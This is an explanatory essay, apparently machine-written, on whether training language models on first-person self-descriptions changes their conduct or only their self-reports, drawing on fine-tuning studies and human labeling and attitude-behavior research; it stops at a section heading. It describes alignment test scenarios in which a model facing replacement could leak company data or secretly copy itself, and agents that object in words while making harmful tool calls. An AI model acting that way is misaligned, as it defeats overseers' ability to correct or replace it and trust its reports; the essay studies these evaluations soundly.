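# Does training a model on first-person self-descriptions change how it later behaves?

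## Background: what the model is trained on and what is measured

A language model is a program that learns from example text to produce text one word at a time. Some of the examples can be about the model itself. A developer who wants a chatbot to be candid about the limits of its knowledge might train it on many conversations in which its replies include the sentence "I always admit when I am unsure." This is a self-description, a first-person statement of what the model is or what it is like. Developers do ask for this trait. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should act, lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors.

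A model's self-report is what it says about itself when asked after training, and its conduct is what it does in tasks that don't ask about itself. Training on self-descriptions could change both, only one, or neither. For example, the model may claim a habit of admitting uncertainty when a user asks about it, and also answer "I'm not certain" to a question about an obscure medieval treaty. It may claim the habit but still invent treaty dates. It may become more candid in its answers while describing itself as before. Or training may affect only how it handles the training sentences themselves. The question is whether self-descriptions change conduct or only self-reports, and whether "I am" sentences differ in this respect from "you should" sentences.

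### How a model learns from a sentence

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. After "So long and thanks for", in their example, a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the program draws a word from this distribution, appends it and repeats. (Models really work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but "word" is close enough here.)

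Training uses the same probabilities. The program feeds in a real text up to some point, looks up the probability p that the model gave to the word that actually comes next, and computes a penalty called the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −ln p

The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Suppose that after "I always admit when I am" a model gives the correct next word, "unsure", a probability of 0.10 and gives "wrong" most of the rest. The loss on "unsure" is −ln 0.10, or about 2.30. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the loss. After some repetitions, "unsure" might have a probability of 0.90 and a loss of 0.11. Since the probabilities must add up to one, "wrong" would then have a probability of at most 0.10. The loss for a whole text is the average over its words, and the model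 predicts each word from the actual preceding words in the text, not from words it generated itself.

That average does not measure how the model responds when a user asks about the treaty. A change to the weights that only ties the sentence to questions about the model's character could lower the average by as much as a change that alters something the model also uses to answer factual questions. Because the model uses the same weights for both kinds of question, some effect on its factual answers would not be surprising, but the formula does not determine the size or direction of that effect. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, distinguish three things a model might learn from first-person text: the wording alone, a generally positive or negative tone, or a belief about itself that then affects other kinds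 of response. Telling these apart requires tests outside the training text.

### Fine-tuning and adapters

Developers usually train a language model in three stages, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call pretraining, instruction tuning and preference alignment. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. In instruction tuning, it trains on requests paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, it learns to favor the better of two candidate replies, usually based on human judgments. Fine-tuning is the general name for further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Instruction tuning is one kind of fine-tuning, and Jurafsky and Martin point out in their chapter on post-training that it uses the same next-word objective and loss as pretraining and changes only the data.

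With conversations, though, the experimenter has to decide which words count toward the loss. Wu and colleagues computed it only on the model's reply and the end of its turn. The user's question still influenced the prediction, but the model was not trained to produce it. This matters when comparing "I am" with "you should", because each word of a self-description in the reply contributes to the loss. A rule in the user's message or in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) may contribute nothing, since it serves only as context.

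Several of the experiments on this question leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on, a low-rank adapter. In the notation of Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, the method replaces each weight matrix W, a large table of numbers, with

W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a constant and B and A are two thin matrices. Training changes B and A and leaves W frozen. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, which is the rank that Wu and colleagues chose, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, under 1% of the original. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the technique, puts the saving for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 at up to 10,000 times fewer trained parameters.

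Adapters also make comparisons clean. Wu and colleagues trained six for each model, one per belief about the self, and attached them one at a time to the same frozen network, so any difference between the versions had to come from the adapters. Training so few numbers could still distort the result. Thinking Machines found that adapters match full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets and fall behind once the data exceed their capacity, which a few hundred short replies should not do. The same tests also showed that adapters learn less well when they are attached only to the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate words to one another, as they were in Wu and colleagues' study.

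### One trait, four kinds of text

A developer can put the same trait into training text in at least four forms.

| Form | Example | Speaker | How the trait appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity-framed | Asked to describe itself, the model replies, "I am someone who admits when I am unsure." | The model | As part of who the model is |
| Instruction-framed | "Admit when you are unsure." | A developer or user | As a rule or request |
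| Third-person document | A magazine article reports that the assistant admits when it is unsure. | An outside writer | As a fact about the model |
| Demonstration | Asked for the date of an obscure treaty, the model replies, "I don't know. Possibly the 1430s." | The model | In action, without a description |

Real datasets are less clear-cut than the table. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) has some of the purest identity-framed data. Hao and Ho wanted to vary what a model's "I" refers to, such as its weights or the process now running. For each version, they built 1,200 short exchanges in which a user asks about identity and the model answers. They then filtered the text to remove any stated or implied preference, intention, action or value judgment. A model trained on these exchanges therefore cannot be copying an action from them in its later behavior.

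Other projects mix the forms. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained models to take on 11 personas, where a persona is the consistent set of traits, values and style that a model expresses as one speaker. They wrote roughly ten first-person assertions for each persona, and contrasted this "I am..." phrasing with an earlier list from Anthropic that used instructions such as "Choose the response which is more...". A teacher model received the assertions and acted them out in conversation. The student model learned from these conversations, which are demonstrations, rather than from the list itself. The student then wrote about its own character, for instance in an encyclopedia biography, and held conversations with itself. It was trained further on those 12,000 texts. A change in the finished model could come from either stage.

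Third-person documents are usually synthetic (machine-written), and developers tend to use them in midtraining, which comes after pretraining and before the model learns to act as an assistant. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, emphasize that such documents do not have the user-and-assistant layout of chat data. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, train first on documents that discuss how the model should behave and why, and then on demonstrations. Google DeepMind follows the same order with Gemini 3 Flash in *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*. One published *Model Spec Midtraining* dataset has 6,400 documents about the cheese preferences of Llama, Meta's assistant, including surveys, audit reports, forum threads and a podcast transcript. Most describe Llama from outside, but one is a first-person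 review of a Monterey Jack under Llama's byline, so training documents are not always in the third person, even within a single dataset.

Demonstrations are also hard to separate from descriptions. Baines and colleagues' documents contained many scenes of models following the desired rules, and for one experiment they had to replace the scenes for certain rules with descriptions of equal length. Wu and colleagues trained on immediate first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each reaction was written to reflect a belief, such as being capable or incapable, and automated screening rejected replies that named the belief. The resulting text expresses a trait in the first person but hardly ever states it, which puts it somewhere between a self-description and a demonstration.

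These differences make it hard to isolate the effect of writing "I am" instead of "you should". Changing the pronoun changes the speaker, and often also moves the sentence from the reply to the prompt, turns a claim into a command and alters which words count toward the loss. Demonstrations add other content, since a reply about a treaty includes details about the treaty and an example of how to phrase doubt. Wu and colleagues came closer than most to holding the words fixed. They presented the same sentences as replies from the model, as the thoughts of someone called Sam, as lines in a first-person log of the model's thoughts and as sample material on a therapy worksheet. They note that these versions still differed in format as well as in whose reactions they were. If one version has a larger effect, the pronoun is therefore only one possible cause.

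### Four levels of measurement

Experimenters also differ in what they count as a change in behavior. Their tests fall into four levels, and the higher levels give stronger evidence of how a model behaves.

The weakest measure is the self-report, in which the experimenter asks the model whether it admits uncertainty or has it rate its agreement with a statement that it does. Self-reports are easy to collect, but they barely test a model that has just been trained on "I always admit when I am unsure", because the right answer was in the training set.

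The next level is the forced-choice scenario, in which the model reads about a situation and picks one of several listed options, and nothing further happens. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) links the two lowest levels by matching self-report statements with scenarios that call for the same trait. In one of Hao and Ho's scenarios, a maintainer proposes to replace the model's weights and delete every copy. The model chooses between labeled options and gives a brief reason. Hao and Ho drew 64 answers per scenario from each version of the model and varied the order of the options so that a preference for a particular position, such as the top, would cancel out.

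For each scenario, Wu and colleagues computed the average log-probability per token of each of six prewritten replies and took the highest-scoring reply as the model's choice, without generating any text. This score is the training loss with its sign reversed, so the "choice" is the reply with the lowest loss. It is evidence of the model's leanings but falls short of a decision.

A stronger test is an unrelated task, meaning one that does not resemble the training text, with answers that can be scored. Wu and colleagues gave their models factual questions with and without the option "I don't know". This let them count how often a model chose that option on questions it answered correctly when the option was absent. The result depends on an answer key, not on the model's opinion of itself. The candor example needs such a key because a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would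 look candid, so the experimenter must check that the model expresses doubt on the questions it gets wrong.

At the top level, the model acts with tools and has to give something up to behave well. In a test by Li and colleagues, the model works as a company's email agent and learns from the messages that it may be replaced. It could prevent this by, for example, leaking company data, though nobody points this out. Behaving well means accepting replacement. Experimenters can also vary how much the model has to give up. Baines and colleagues simulated a shipping business, without tools, in which the model can follow a charter of rules or hire the cheapest crew. They raised the price of following the charter to see when the model would stop. For the candor example, one could ask an agent to complete a client report that is missing a figure, when a checker rejects any report with a gap.

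Tests that give a model tools need separate scores for what the model says and what it does, because it can voice an ethical objection and still make the harmful tool call. *Lumen-bench* (2026) calls this the say-do gap and treats it as its own category. An auditor who reads only the text may record such a case as a safe refusal, while one who only counts tool calls can't distinguish harmful calls from defensive ones.

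The case for ranking tool use above described scenarios comes from Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*. They consider a scenario that tells the model it will soon be retired and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in that position would instead receive lunch plans, a fire safety policy, office gossip and, somewhere among them, an email about a new model version. It would have to notice that the email matters and act without a list of options. Its outputs would also differ, because the software around it turns them into commands and returns the results as new inputs. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and leave open how far answers to descriptions predict an agent's actions. That uncertainty is enough reason to give a forced choice less weight, but not to ignore it.

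### Three views

The findings at these levels can be interpreted in three ways. On the first, self-descriptions change behavior, so a model that learns to call itself candid becomes more candid in tasks that the training text never mentioned. On the second, they mainly change what the model says, while its behavior still follows the examples and rewards in the rest of its training. On the third, they affect behavior indirectly. When demonstrations are consistent with several motives, self-descriptions make the model more likely to learn one of them over the others.

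## What happens to people who describe or label themselves

Miller, Brickman and Bolen (1975), in *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior*, compared two ways of teaching fifth graders (about ten years old) not to litter and to clean up after others. One group repeatedly heard that they were neat and tidy people, and another that they should be neat and tidy. A control group heard neither message. Telling children they were tidy changed their behavior considerably more than telling them they should be.

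The study measured the children's use of the wastebasket. Macmillan's *Effect of attribution compared with persuasion*, a textbook figure of the results, shows the largest gain among children who were told they were tidy. The delayed tests came several weeks after the initial ones. Litter is a good test of conduct because people approve of tidiness far more often than they practice it. *Using cognitive dissonance to encourage water conservation* (Dickerson et al., 1992) cites a 1972 study in which 94% of 500 people favored removing litter, but only 2% picked up a piece the experimenter had left in their way.

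Miller, Brickman and Bolen then ran a similar experiment with arithmetic, in which second graders who were repeatedly told they were good at math improved their scores more than children in the other groups. This result is harder to dismiss as politeness, because a child can put a wrapper in the bin just to please a watching teacher, but improving a math score takes more than wanting to please.

Both messages came from an adult, though, so the children were not describing themselves. The messages differed in whether they described the children or instructed them, and also in what they implied, since telling a child that she should be tidy suggests that she isn't. A developer who replaces "you should check facts" with "I am someone who checks facts" changes both the speaker and that implication.

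### Describing oneself before acting

In other experiments, people described themselves. In *Self-perceptions following social interaction* (Fazio, Effrein and Falender, 1981), an experimenter interviewed 40 undergraduates, asking some of them questions that drew out introverted answers and others questions that drew out extraverted ones. Almost anyone asked how to liven up a dull party, for example, will give an extraverted answer, because a cooperative person answers the question even if the answer is not typical of them.

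Afterward the students described themselves, and then each met a confederate, someone secretly working for the experimenters. Students whose earlier questions had drawn extraverted answers rated themselves as more extraverted than the others did, and they also acted more extraverted with the confederate.

The self-ratings alone would be weak evidence. McNulty and Swann report that critics dismissed laboratory changes in self-ratings because the experimenter's presence and cues in the setting may have pushed participants to change their answers. That objection applies less to the students' behavior with the confederate, because they were then dealing with another person in an ordinary social situation. The study is still small, and the trait is mild. The students had also recalled occasions on which they were outgoing, rather than simply repeating "I am outgoing," so they had supplied evidence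 for the description as well as the description itself. The closest match in a training set would be text that mixes self-descriptions with examples of the trait.

An audience seems to strengthen the effect. In *Self-Concept Change and Self-Presentation*, Tice (1992) asked people to portray themselves as having a certain trait, either in front of someone else or anonymously. Doing so in front of someone changed their view of themselves more, and the change extended to their behavior. Tice drew on an old idea in social psychology called the looking-glass self. *Reflected Appraisal Through a 21st-Century Looking Glass*, by Wallace and Tice, explains it as the influence that people's beliefs about how others see them have on how they see themselves. The replies a chatbot is trained on are all addressed to a user, but the training loss doesn't depend on whether anyone sees them, so it is unclear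 whether this finding has any counterpart in a model.

### Self-perception and the foot in the door

The best-known explanation for these results is Daryl Bem's self-perception theory. As Sivacek (1980) summarizes it in *An Incentive-Aroused Suspicion Analysis of the Overjustification Effect*, people infer their attitudes and other inner states by observing their own behavior and the circumstances that control it. For example, someone who freely spends an evening on a puzzle concludes that they must enjoy puzzles. Someone who was paid to do it has less reason to conclude this, because the money explains why they did it. The theory is most useful when people don't already know what they think, and Lumen Learning's open textbook introduces it with a student who is unsure how he feels about schoolwork.

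Bem's theory would apply to the classroom roughly as follows. A child who picks up a wrapper after being told that children should be tidy can attribute the act to the teacher's demand. If the teacher has instead been calling the children tidy, there is no demand to explain the act, so the child can conclude that they are a tidy person and act accordingly next time. Bem's theory covers the inference from the act to the self-view. The step from the self-view to later behavior is an additional assumption, and it is the one that matters for the question of self-descriptions.

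Freedman and Fraser's foot-in-the-door experiments (*Compliance Without Pressure*, 1966) are the usual evidence for that step. They asked householders for a small favor, such as displaying a little sign about safe driving or signing a petition. Later a different person asked them to put a large, ugly sign on their front lawn. Those who had done the small favor agreed far more often than those who got only the large request. Even a small favor on an unrelated topic made people more likely to agree, which suggests that they had come to see themselves as the sort who go along with good causes, not just as supporters of safe driving.

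Another possible explanation is that people found the first exchange pleasant and expected the next one to be pleasant too. In *Modifying socially-conscious behavior*, Scott (1977) tested the technique in a field experiment and found that it worked, but found only modest support for the self-perception account. The effect on conduct therefore has better support than the claim that a changed self-view causes it. Similarly, a model's self-reports and conduct could both change after training without either change causing the other.

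### "Being a voter"

*Motivating voter turnout by invoking the self* (Bryan, Walton and colleagues, 2011) tested a much lighter treatment than weeks of praise or a steered interview. It changed a verb to a noun. People answered ten survey questions about an upcoming election, which asked half the people how important it was "to be a voter" and the other half how important it was "to vote". The theory was that the noun presents voting as part of who someone is, so voting becomes a way to claim a desirable identity. Among 34 people in an online survey, the noun raised average interest in registering from 3.4 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

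Two field experiments then used official records to check who actually voted, and the noun appeared to raise turnout by 11 to 14 percentage points. Gerber, Huber and Fang (2020), in *Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues*, set these beside three later tests in which Gerber and Huber took part:

| Election | People compared | Turnout with verb | Noun minus verb |
|---|---|---|---|
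| 2008 presidential, California | 88 | 82% | +14 points |
| 2009 governor, New Jersey | 214 | 79% | +11 points |
| 2014 primaries, three states | 4,468 | 31% | −1 point |
| 2015 governors and Houston mayor | 3,078 | 44% | −2 points |
| 2016 presidential, seven states | 1,678 | 79% | −3 points |

The early results rest on very few people. In California the turnout rates were 95.5% and 81.8%. If the two groups were equal in size, that is 42 people out of 44 against 36 out of 44, a difference of six voters. The standard error of a difference between two proportions, a measure of how much it would vary by chance from one sample to another, is

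SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the turnout rates and n₁ and n₂ the group sizes. For California it comes to about 6.6 points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors on each side of the estimate, so the data fit any effect from about 1 point to 27. For the 2014 primaries the standard error is 1.4 points.

The early effect was suspiciously large. Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016) point out in *Subtle linguistic cues may not affect voter behavior* that a typical piece of nonpartisan mail raises turnout by about half a point and a live call from a volunteer by 2.9 points. In their own experiment, callers phoned registered voters in Michigan, Missouri and Tennessee during the four days before the 2014 primaries. People got the noun survey, the verb survey, a placebo question about grocery shopping, or a short standard reminder that an election was coming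 and that many citizens would vote. Compared with the placebo, the reminder raised turnout by 2.1 points, the noun survey by 0.9 and the verb survey by 1.3. Neither survey's gain was distinguishable from chance.

In the same experiment, people who heard the noun wording gave the caller more positive answers on seven of the ten questions and on the scale as a whole, yet they were no more likely to vote. Some of that shift may be an artifact, because "How important is it to be a voter?" is not quite the same question as "How important is it to vote?" But anyone who looked only at the answers would have concluded that the noun wording worked. *Motivating Future Voters* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,500 people who seldom vote, in which "I Will Vote" stickers raised voting intentions more than "I Voted" stickers did. This result calls for the same caution, because intentions are self-reports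 and turnout may not follow them.

Three of the four original authors answered that the 2014 primaries were a poor test, because few people would feel proud of being a voter in an election that hardly anyone noticed. Nearly half of those races were uncontested, and under a tenth were competitive enough to attract much public attention. *Do Subtle Linguistic Interventions Priming a Social Identity as a Voter* (Gerber, Huber and Fang, 2018) therefore tested the effect in more prominent elections, three for governor and one for mayor of Houston, and again found no gain.

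Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, reanalyzed the data from that test and reached the opposite conclusion. They objected that the published analysis adjusted for 95 background variables, many of them closely correlated, which gave 232 of the 3,078 participants an outsized influence on the estimate. They also objected to the test's timing. The original experiments reached people on the day before the election or before 9 a.m. on election day, while the 2018 test began three days before the election and continued until the polls closed, by which time many participants must already have voted.

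To avoid picking a convenient analysis of their own, they ran 270 regressions that they considered defensible. The median estimate was that the noun raised turnout by 3.6 points. They then shuffled the noun and verb labels at random 10,000 times and reran everything. Only 1.5% of the shuffled datasets produced a median that large. Among people who took the survey one or two days before the election the estimate rose to 4.2 points, and among those who took it three days before there was little sign of an effect. (The journal later attached a correction to the article.)

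The complaint about the 95 variables is serious, and the reanalysis makes a small effect more plausible than the published null result suggests. The timing argument is weaker. Excluding people who had probably already voted makes sense, but the theory gave no reason to expect a boundary between two days and three, and Bryan and colleagues found that boundary in the same data they used to defend the effect. Even by their figures, the effect is well under half the size that the first studies reported.

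Gerber, Huber and Fang ran a better test during the 2016 presidential election. They fixed the design and analysis in advance, used an online survey and reached people only on the day before the vote. Turnout was 75.9% with the noun, 78.5% with the verb and 77.8% among people who had answered questions about shopping. By the formula above, the 95% interval for noun minus verb is about −6.5 to +1.3 points, which excludes both the original effects and the 4.2 points from the reanalysis. In the three closely fought states, the estimate was +0.8 and the interval reached about 6 points, so a modest effect in a close race remains possible, but the double-digit effect almost certainly does not exist.

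Noun wording has worked better outside politics. *How subtle linguistic cues prevent unethical behaviors* is a 2020 replication in Japanese, and reviewers approved its plan in advance. In it, a moral reminder with an identity noun (along the lines of "don't be a cheater") reduced dishonesty more than the same reminder with a verb. The noun names an identity people want to avoid, and participants could cheat right after the reminder.

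A label can also do harm. In *Asking Children to "Be Helpers" Can Backfire After Setbacks*, Foster-Hanson, Cimpian and colleagues (2020) asked four- and five-year-olds either "to help" or to "be helpers". The wording made little difference while things went well. After failing at a task, such as spilling something they were trying to pour, the children asked to "be helpers" had more negative attitudes than the others, and in a second experiment they helped less after running into difficulty. They may have concluded from one failed attempt that they weren't helpers.

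### When labels worked, and what to expect of models

The most obvious difference between the tidy fifth graders and the voters is that the children heard the label repeatedly, while the voters saw the noun in a single short survey. Experimenters were still measuring the label's effects on the children weeks later. Fine-tuning is more like the children's experience, since a model may train on hundreds of self-descriptions, several times each. If models resemble the children, identity-framed data should change their behavior as well as their self-reports, and more than an equal amount of instruction-framed data would. If they resemble the voters, rewording "I check facts" as "I am a fact-checker" should raise the model's ratings of itself but barely change its error rate.

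Bryan, one of the researchers who believe in the noun effect, said in National Geographic's *The power of nouns* that the noun has to name an identity people want to take on, and that "energy saver" and "environmentalist" did not feel desirable enough. It is hard to say what would make a label desirable to a language model. It would be easier to test whether a label's effect depends on how much the pretraining text describes the behavior of people with that label. Human writing often describes careful editors checking things, so "I am a careful editor" might affect more tasks than an invented label.

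Several of these accounts also imply that labels work best on people with little experience to contradict them. The field experiments in *Walking the walk* (2018) are consistent with this, since a pledge to vote raised young people's turnout, especially among those who had not voted before. The noun experiments do not fit the idea, because among 388 registered people with no record of voting, Gerber and colleagues found turnout of 3.2% with the noun and 3.5% with the verb. If the idea also holds for models, self-descriptions should have more effect on matters where the model has no settled habit, such as which cheese it prefers, than on habits that earlier training has reinforced thousands of times.

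The "helpers" result gives a more specific prediction that a developer would want to check before relying on identity-framed data. Suppose one model has learned "I am someone who gets the facts right", another has learned "check facts before answering", and both make several errors in a conversation. If the label works as it did in the children, the first model should get worse after the errors, perhaps by checking less or giving up on the task, while the second keeps following its rule. A test that starts a new conversation for each question would not detect this difference.

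Self-perception theory also predicts that a person who acts under orders learns less about themselves from the act than a person who acts freely. If something similar happens in training, demonstrations of careful answers should change a model's self-reports less when each one follows the instruction "be careful" than when the same answers are given without that instruction.

All of these predictions assume that a label affects a model in roughly the way it affects a person, but a model can't check the label against past experience as a person can. *Self-Schemata and Processing Information About the Self* (Markus, 1977) describes people's beliefs about themselves as generalizations from past experience that guide how they process new information about themselves. A boy who has left wrappers on the floor all year can compare "you are tidy" with that record and decide that the teacher is wrong.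 He can also take the label as a compliment or a trick.

Fine-tuning has no such step. It raises the probability of the sentence whether or not the sentence matches anything the model has done. At the start of training, the labels that a person would be most inclined to reject even change the model's weights the most, because less probable words get a stronger push. When the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct next word, the upward push on that word's raw score, from which the model computes p, is 1 − p. If the model gives "tidy" a probability of 0.10 after "I am", the push is 0.9. Once the probability has reached 0.90, the push is 0.1.

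This could make self-descriptions affect models more than people, because a model has no doubt to overcome. It also makes it easier to produce a self-description with no behavior behind it. A child who comes to believe that he is tidy has usually done something tidy to base the belief on, and the students in the steered interviews had their memories, but a model can learn to produce "I am tidy" with near certainty from text that contains no tidy act.

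## Why people's statements about themselves often fail to predict their conduct

The comic strip *Attitudes vs. Actions* (Fetter-Vorm, 2017) retells a tour of the United States that the sociologist Richard LaPiere began in 1931 with a young Chinese couple. Prejudice against Asians was common, and LaPiere expected hotels and restaurants to turn the couple away, but only one of 251 did. Six months later he wrote to the same places to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 (92%) said no.

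The owners in this study behaved better than they said they would, although people usually cite say-do gaps as evidence of hypocrisy. The comparison is also rough, because the person who answered the letter may not have been the clerk who met the couple, and the couple arrived with a white professor, whom the letter didn't mention. Dockery and Bedeian (1989) argue in *Attitudes versus actions* that later writers misread the study. LaPiere used "attitude" to mean a tendency to act in a certain way, so the gap he found was between people's real attitudes and their answers to a questionnaire, and he was warning researchers about questionnaires.

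A later study by Linn found the more familiar gap, in which people do less than they said they would. As Kruglanski and colleagues describe it, white women said whether they would pose for a widely distributed photograph with a black man, and later received what looked like a real request to do so. For 59% of them, the response didn't match the earlier answer, and the mismatch was largest among those who had sounded most favorable. Some of that pattern is to be expected, because a woman who had agreed to everything could depart from her answer only by agreeing to less.

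In 1969, Allan Wicker reviewed studies that compared people's attitudes with their actions. *The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors* (Frymier and Nadler, 2017) quotes his conclusion that attitudes were much more likely to have little or no relation to actions than a close one. If he was right, asking people about themselves usually does little to predict what they will do.

### Matching the question to the act

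Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, replied that many of these studies had compared attitudes with acts that did not match them. Attitudes and acts each have a target, an action, a context and a time, although a survey question may leave some of these unspecified. They reviewed the research and found strong relations only when the question and the act matched closely on at least the target and the action.

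Suppose a researcher asks people how much they care about the environment, then counts who takes glass bottles to the supermarket's recycling bin on Friday. The question doesn't mention bottles, the bin or Friday. Someone can care a great deal and have no bottles that week, or no car. Answers to "How do you feel about taking your bottles to the supermarket bin this Friday?" should predict the trip much better. In his letter, LaPiere asked about the same action he had observed, accepting guests, but he asked about a whole ethnic group instead of two well-behaved people standing at the desk.

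General attitudes do predict something, though. According to *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, a later chapter by Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, they correlate well with patterns of behavior but not with specific acts. There is a statistical reason to expect this. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. If an attitude has a correlation of r with each of k acts, and the acts have a correlation of c with one another, then the attitude's correlation with the average of all k acts (each put on the same scale) is

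r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)c)

If concern for the environment had a correlation of r = 0.15 with any single environmental act, and any two such acts had a correlation of c = 0.10, concern would barely predict whether someone recycles their bottles on a particular Friday. Its correlation with the average of 20 different environmental acts would be 0.39, because the accidents that decide any single act, such as a broken car, partly cancel out.

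Tests of language models need the same care. A model's agreement with "I am careful with facts" might barely help predict whether it will get one treaty date right, yet still correlate with error rates across many differently trained versions, measured over several hundred questions. A single mismatch is therefore weak evidence of a gap between what a model says about itself and what it does. A close match can also mislead, because it is easy to get when the self-report question and the forced-choice scenario describe nearly the same situation.

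The matching principle could be used to excuse any failed prediction, since a question and an act always differ in some way. It also does not justify using self-reports in place of observation. *Attitudes and behavior*, a literature review, concludes that most studies find relations between the two that are large enough to suggest real causal forces, but too small for answers about attitudes to replace measures of behavior.

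### Changing what people intend

A statement like "I intend to exercise five times a week" names a specific act, so intentions correspond more closely to behavior than general attitudes do. They are also better predictors of behavior. Prestwich (2015) cites a summary of 422 studies with 82,107 participants in which intentions accounted for 28% of the variance in behavior, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.53.

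Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, put the average correlation between intentions and later behavior at 0.42 across 465 studies. We can't tell from this correlation what would happen if someone's intentions changed. A woman who has run every morning for ten years intends to run tomorrow and probably will, but the habit may explain both. In the studies that took past behavior into account, the correlation was 0.22. Even that adjustment can't establish that intentions cause behavior, because other things that affect both may remain.

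An experiment can do better by randomly assigning people to a treatment that strengthens their intentions or to a control group, then comparing how the two groups behave. Random assignment should make habits and circumstances about equal in both groups, so a later difference must come from the treatment. Psychologists were slow to run such experiments. In a 1963 address, published as *Behavioral Support for Opinion Change*, Leon Festinger complained that only a few studies had examined whether changing people's attitudes changes their behavior, and that the results were somewhat contrary to expectations.

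Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, found 47 suitable experiments. They expressed the effects as d, the difference between the average of the treated group and the average of the control group, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary:

d = (treated average − control average) / standard deviation

The treatments raised intentions by d = 0.66 and changed behavior by d = 0.36, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the control group but scored higher on behavior than only about 64%. Suppose intentions to exercise have a standard deviation of 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, and weekly workouts have a standard deviation of two. The treatment would then add about one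 point of intention and 0.7 workouts a week.

Conner and Norman set this result beside several others:

| What the experiments tried to change | Tests | Change in intention or attitude (d) | Change in behavior (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentions, many behaviors | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Intentions, many behaviors, where the attempt failed | 15 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Intentions to be physically active | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
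| Intentions about physical activity or diet | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Attitudes, many behaviors | 87 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

The 15 failed attempts also come from Webb and Sheeran's review, and they complicate its headline result. Those treatments barely affected intentions, yet behavior still changed by 0.20. A program that urges people to exercise may also make them more confident or teach them how to begin. If the successful programs had similar side benefits, the change in intention would account for only about 0.16 of their 0.36 change in behavior. This estimate is crude because the two sets of studies may differ in other ways. But intentions probably have some effect, because the experiments that changed them more also tended to change behavior more (a correlation of 0.57).

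Part of the drop from 0.66 to 0.36 may also come from noisy measurement rather than from people failing to do what they intended. Behavior several weeks later is often harder to measure than an answer on a scale, and a noisier measure has a larger standard deviation, which makes d smaller. Even so, a researcher who only asked people about their intentions would have expected a larger change in behavior than the one that followed.

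Intentions predict behavior best when they are stable. In one study that Conner and Norman cite, the correlation between intention and behavior was 0.60 for people whose intentions stayed steady and 0.27 for people whose intentions shifted. A strong self-identity appears to help too. In five of seven tests, intending to exercise was more closely linked to exercising among people who saw physical activity as part of who they were. This fits the labeling experiment with the "tidy" children, but people may also see themselves as runners because they already run, as self-perception theory would predict.

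### Rewarding the words, then rewarding the match

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the words themselves. Correspondence training, which rewards people when what they say matches what they do, comes closer. It began with Risley and Hart (1968), in *Developing Correspondence Between the Non-Verbal and Verbal Behavior of Preschool Children*. They worked with two groups of six children from poor families, aged about four or five. The experimenters chose play materials that the children rarely touched, such as blocks or paints, and asked at the end of the day what each child had played with. Depending on the condition, a child could earn a snack in different ways. The results for one group were:

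| What earned a snack | What changed |
|---|---|
| Saying they had used the material, true or not | More reports of using it, but little or no change in use |
| Saying so on a day when they really had used it | All six children used the material |
| Saying so about another material, true or not, after several rounds of both conditions | Use of that material rose as well |

The children gave their reports after playtime, so a snack given for a report could only affect the next day's play, at least 22 hours later. At first, children who wanted the snack learned to say "I played with the blocks" without playing with them. After enough practice with true reports, rewarding the children for saying they had used a material was enough to get them to use it, even though nobody was checking any more.

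When the experimenters began to require true reports from the other group, the children claimed to have used the material less often, until their reports matched their occasional use. They did not play with it more. Later conditions with this group suggested that the training would change the children's play only if they kept making the reports at a high rate. A reward for accuracy can therefore close the gap between words and conduct by changing either one, and it does not determine which.

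Later experiments found the same difference between rewarding children for what they said and rewarding them when their words matched their actions. In a 1976 study of sharing and praising among 32 preschoolers, rewarding reports of sharing produced more reports but no more sharing, while rewarding true reports increased sharing. In a 1987 study, three children all promised to choose a healthy snack once promises earned a reward, but their choices didn't change. They picked the healthy snack when the reward required them to keep the promise, and occasional rewards then maintained the habit for seven weeks. Rewarding words alone did work for a while with one four-year-old girl, who did what she said for 12 days, then stopped entirely, and started again as soon as the reward depended on her actions matching her words.

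In *Developing Correspondence between Children's Words and Deeds*, Israel and O'Leary (1973) had some preschoolers say what they would play with and then play, while others played and then reported what they had done. Speaking first worked better for getting the children's words and actions to match. Unlike Risley and Hart, they found no sign that the training carried over to new materials.

### Whether the child's own words matter

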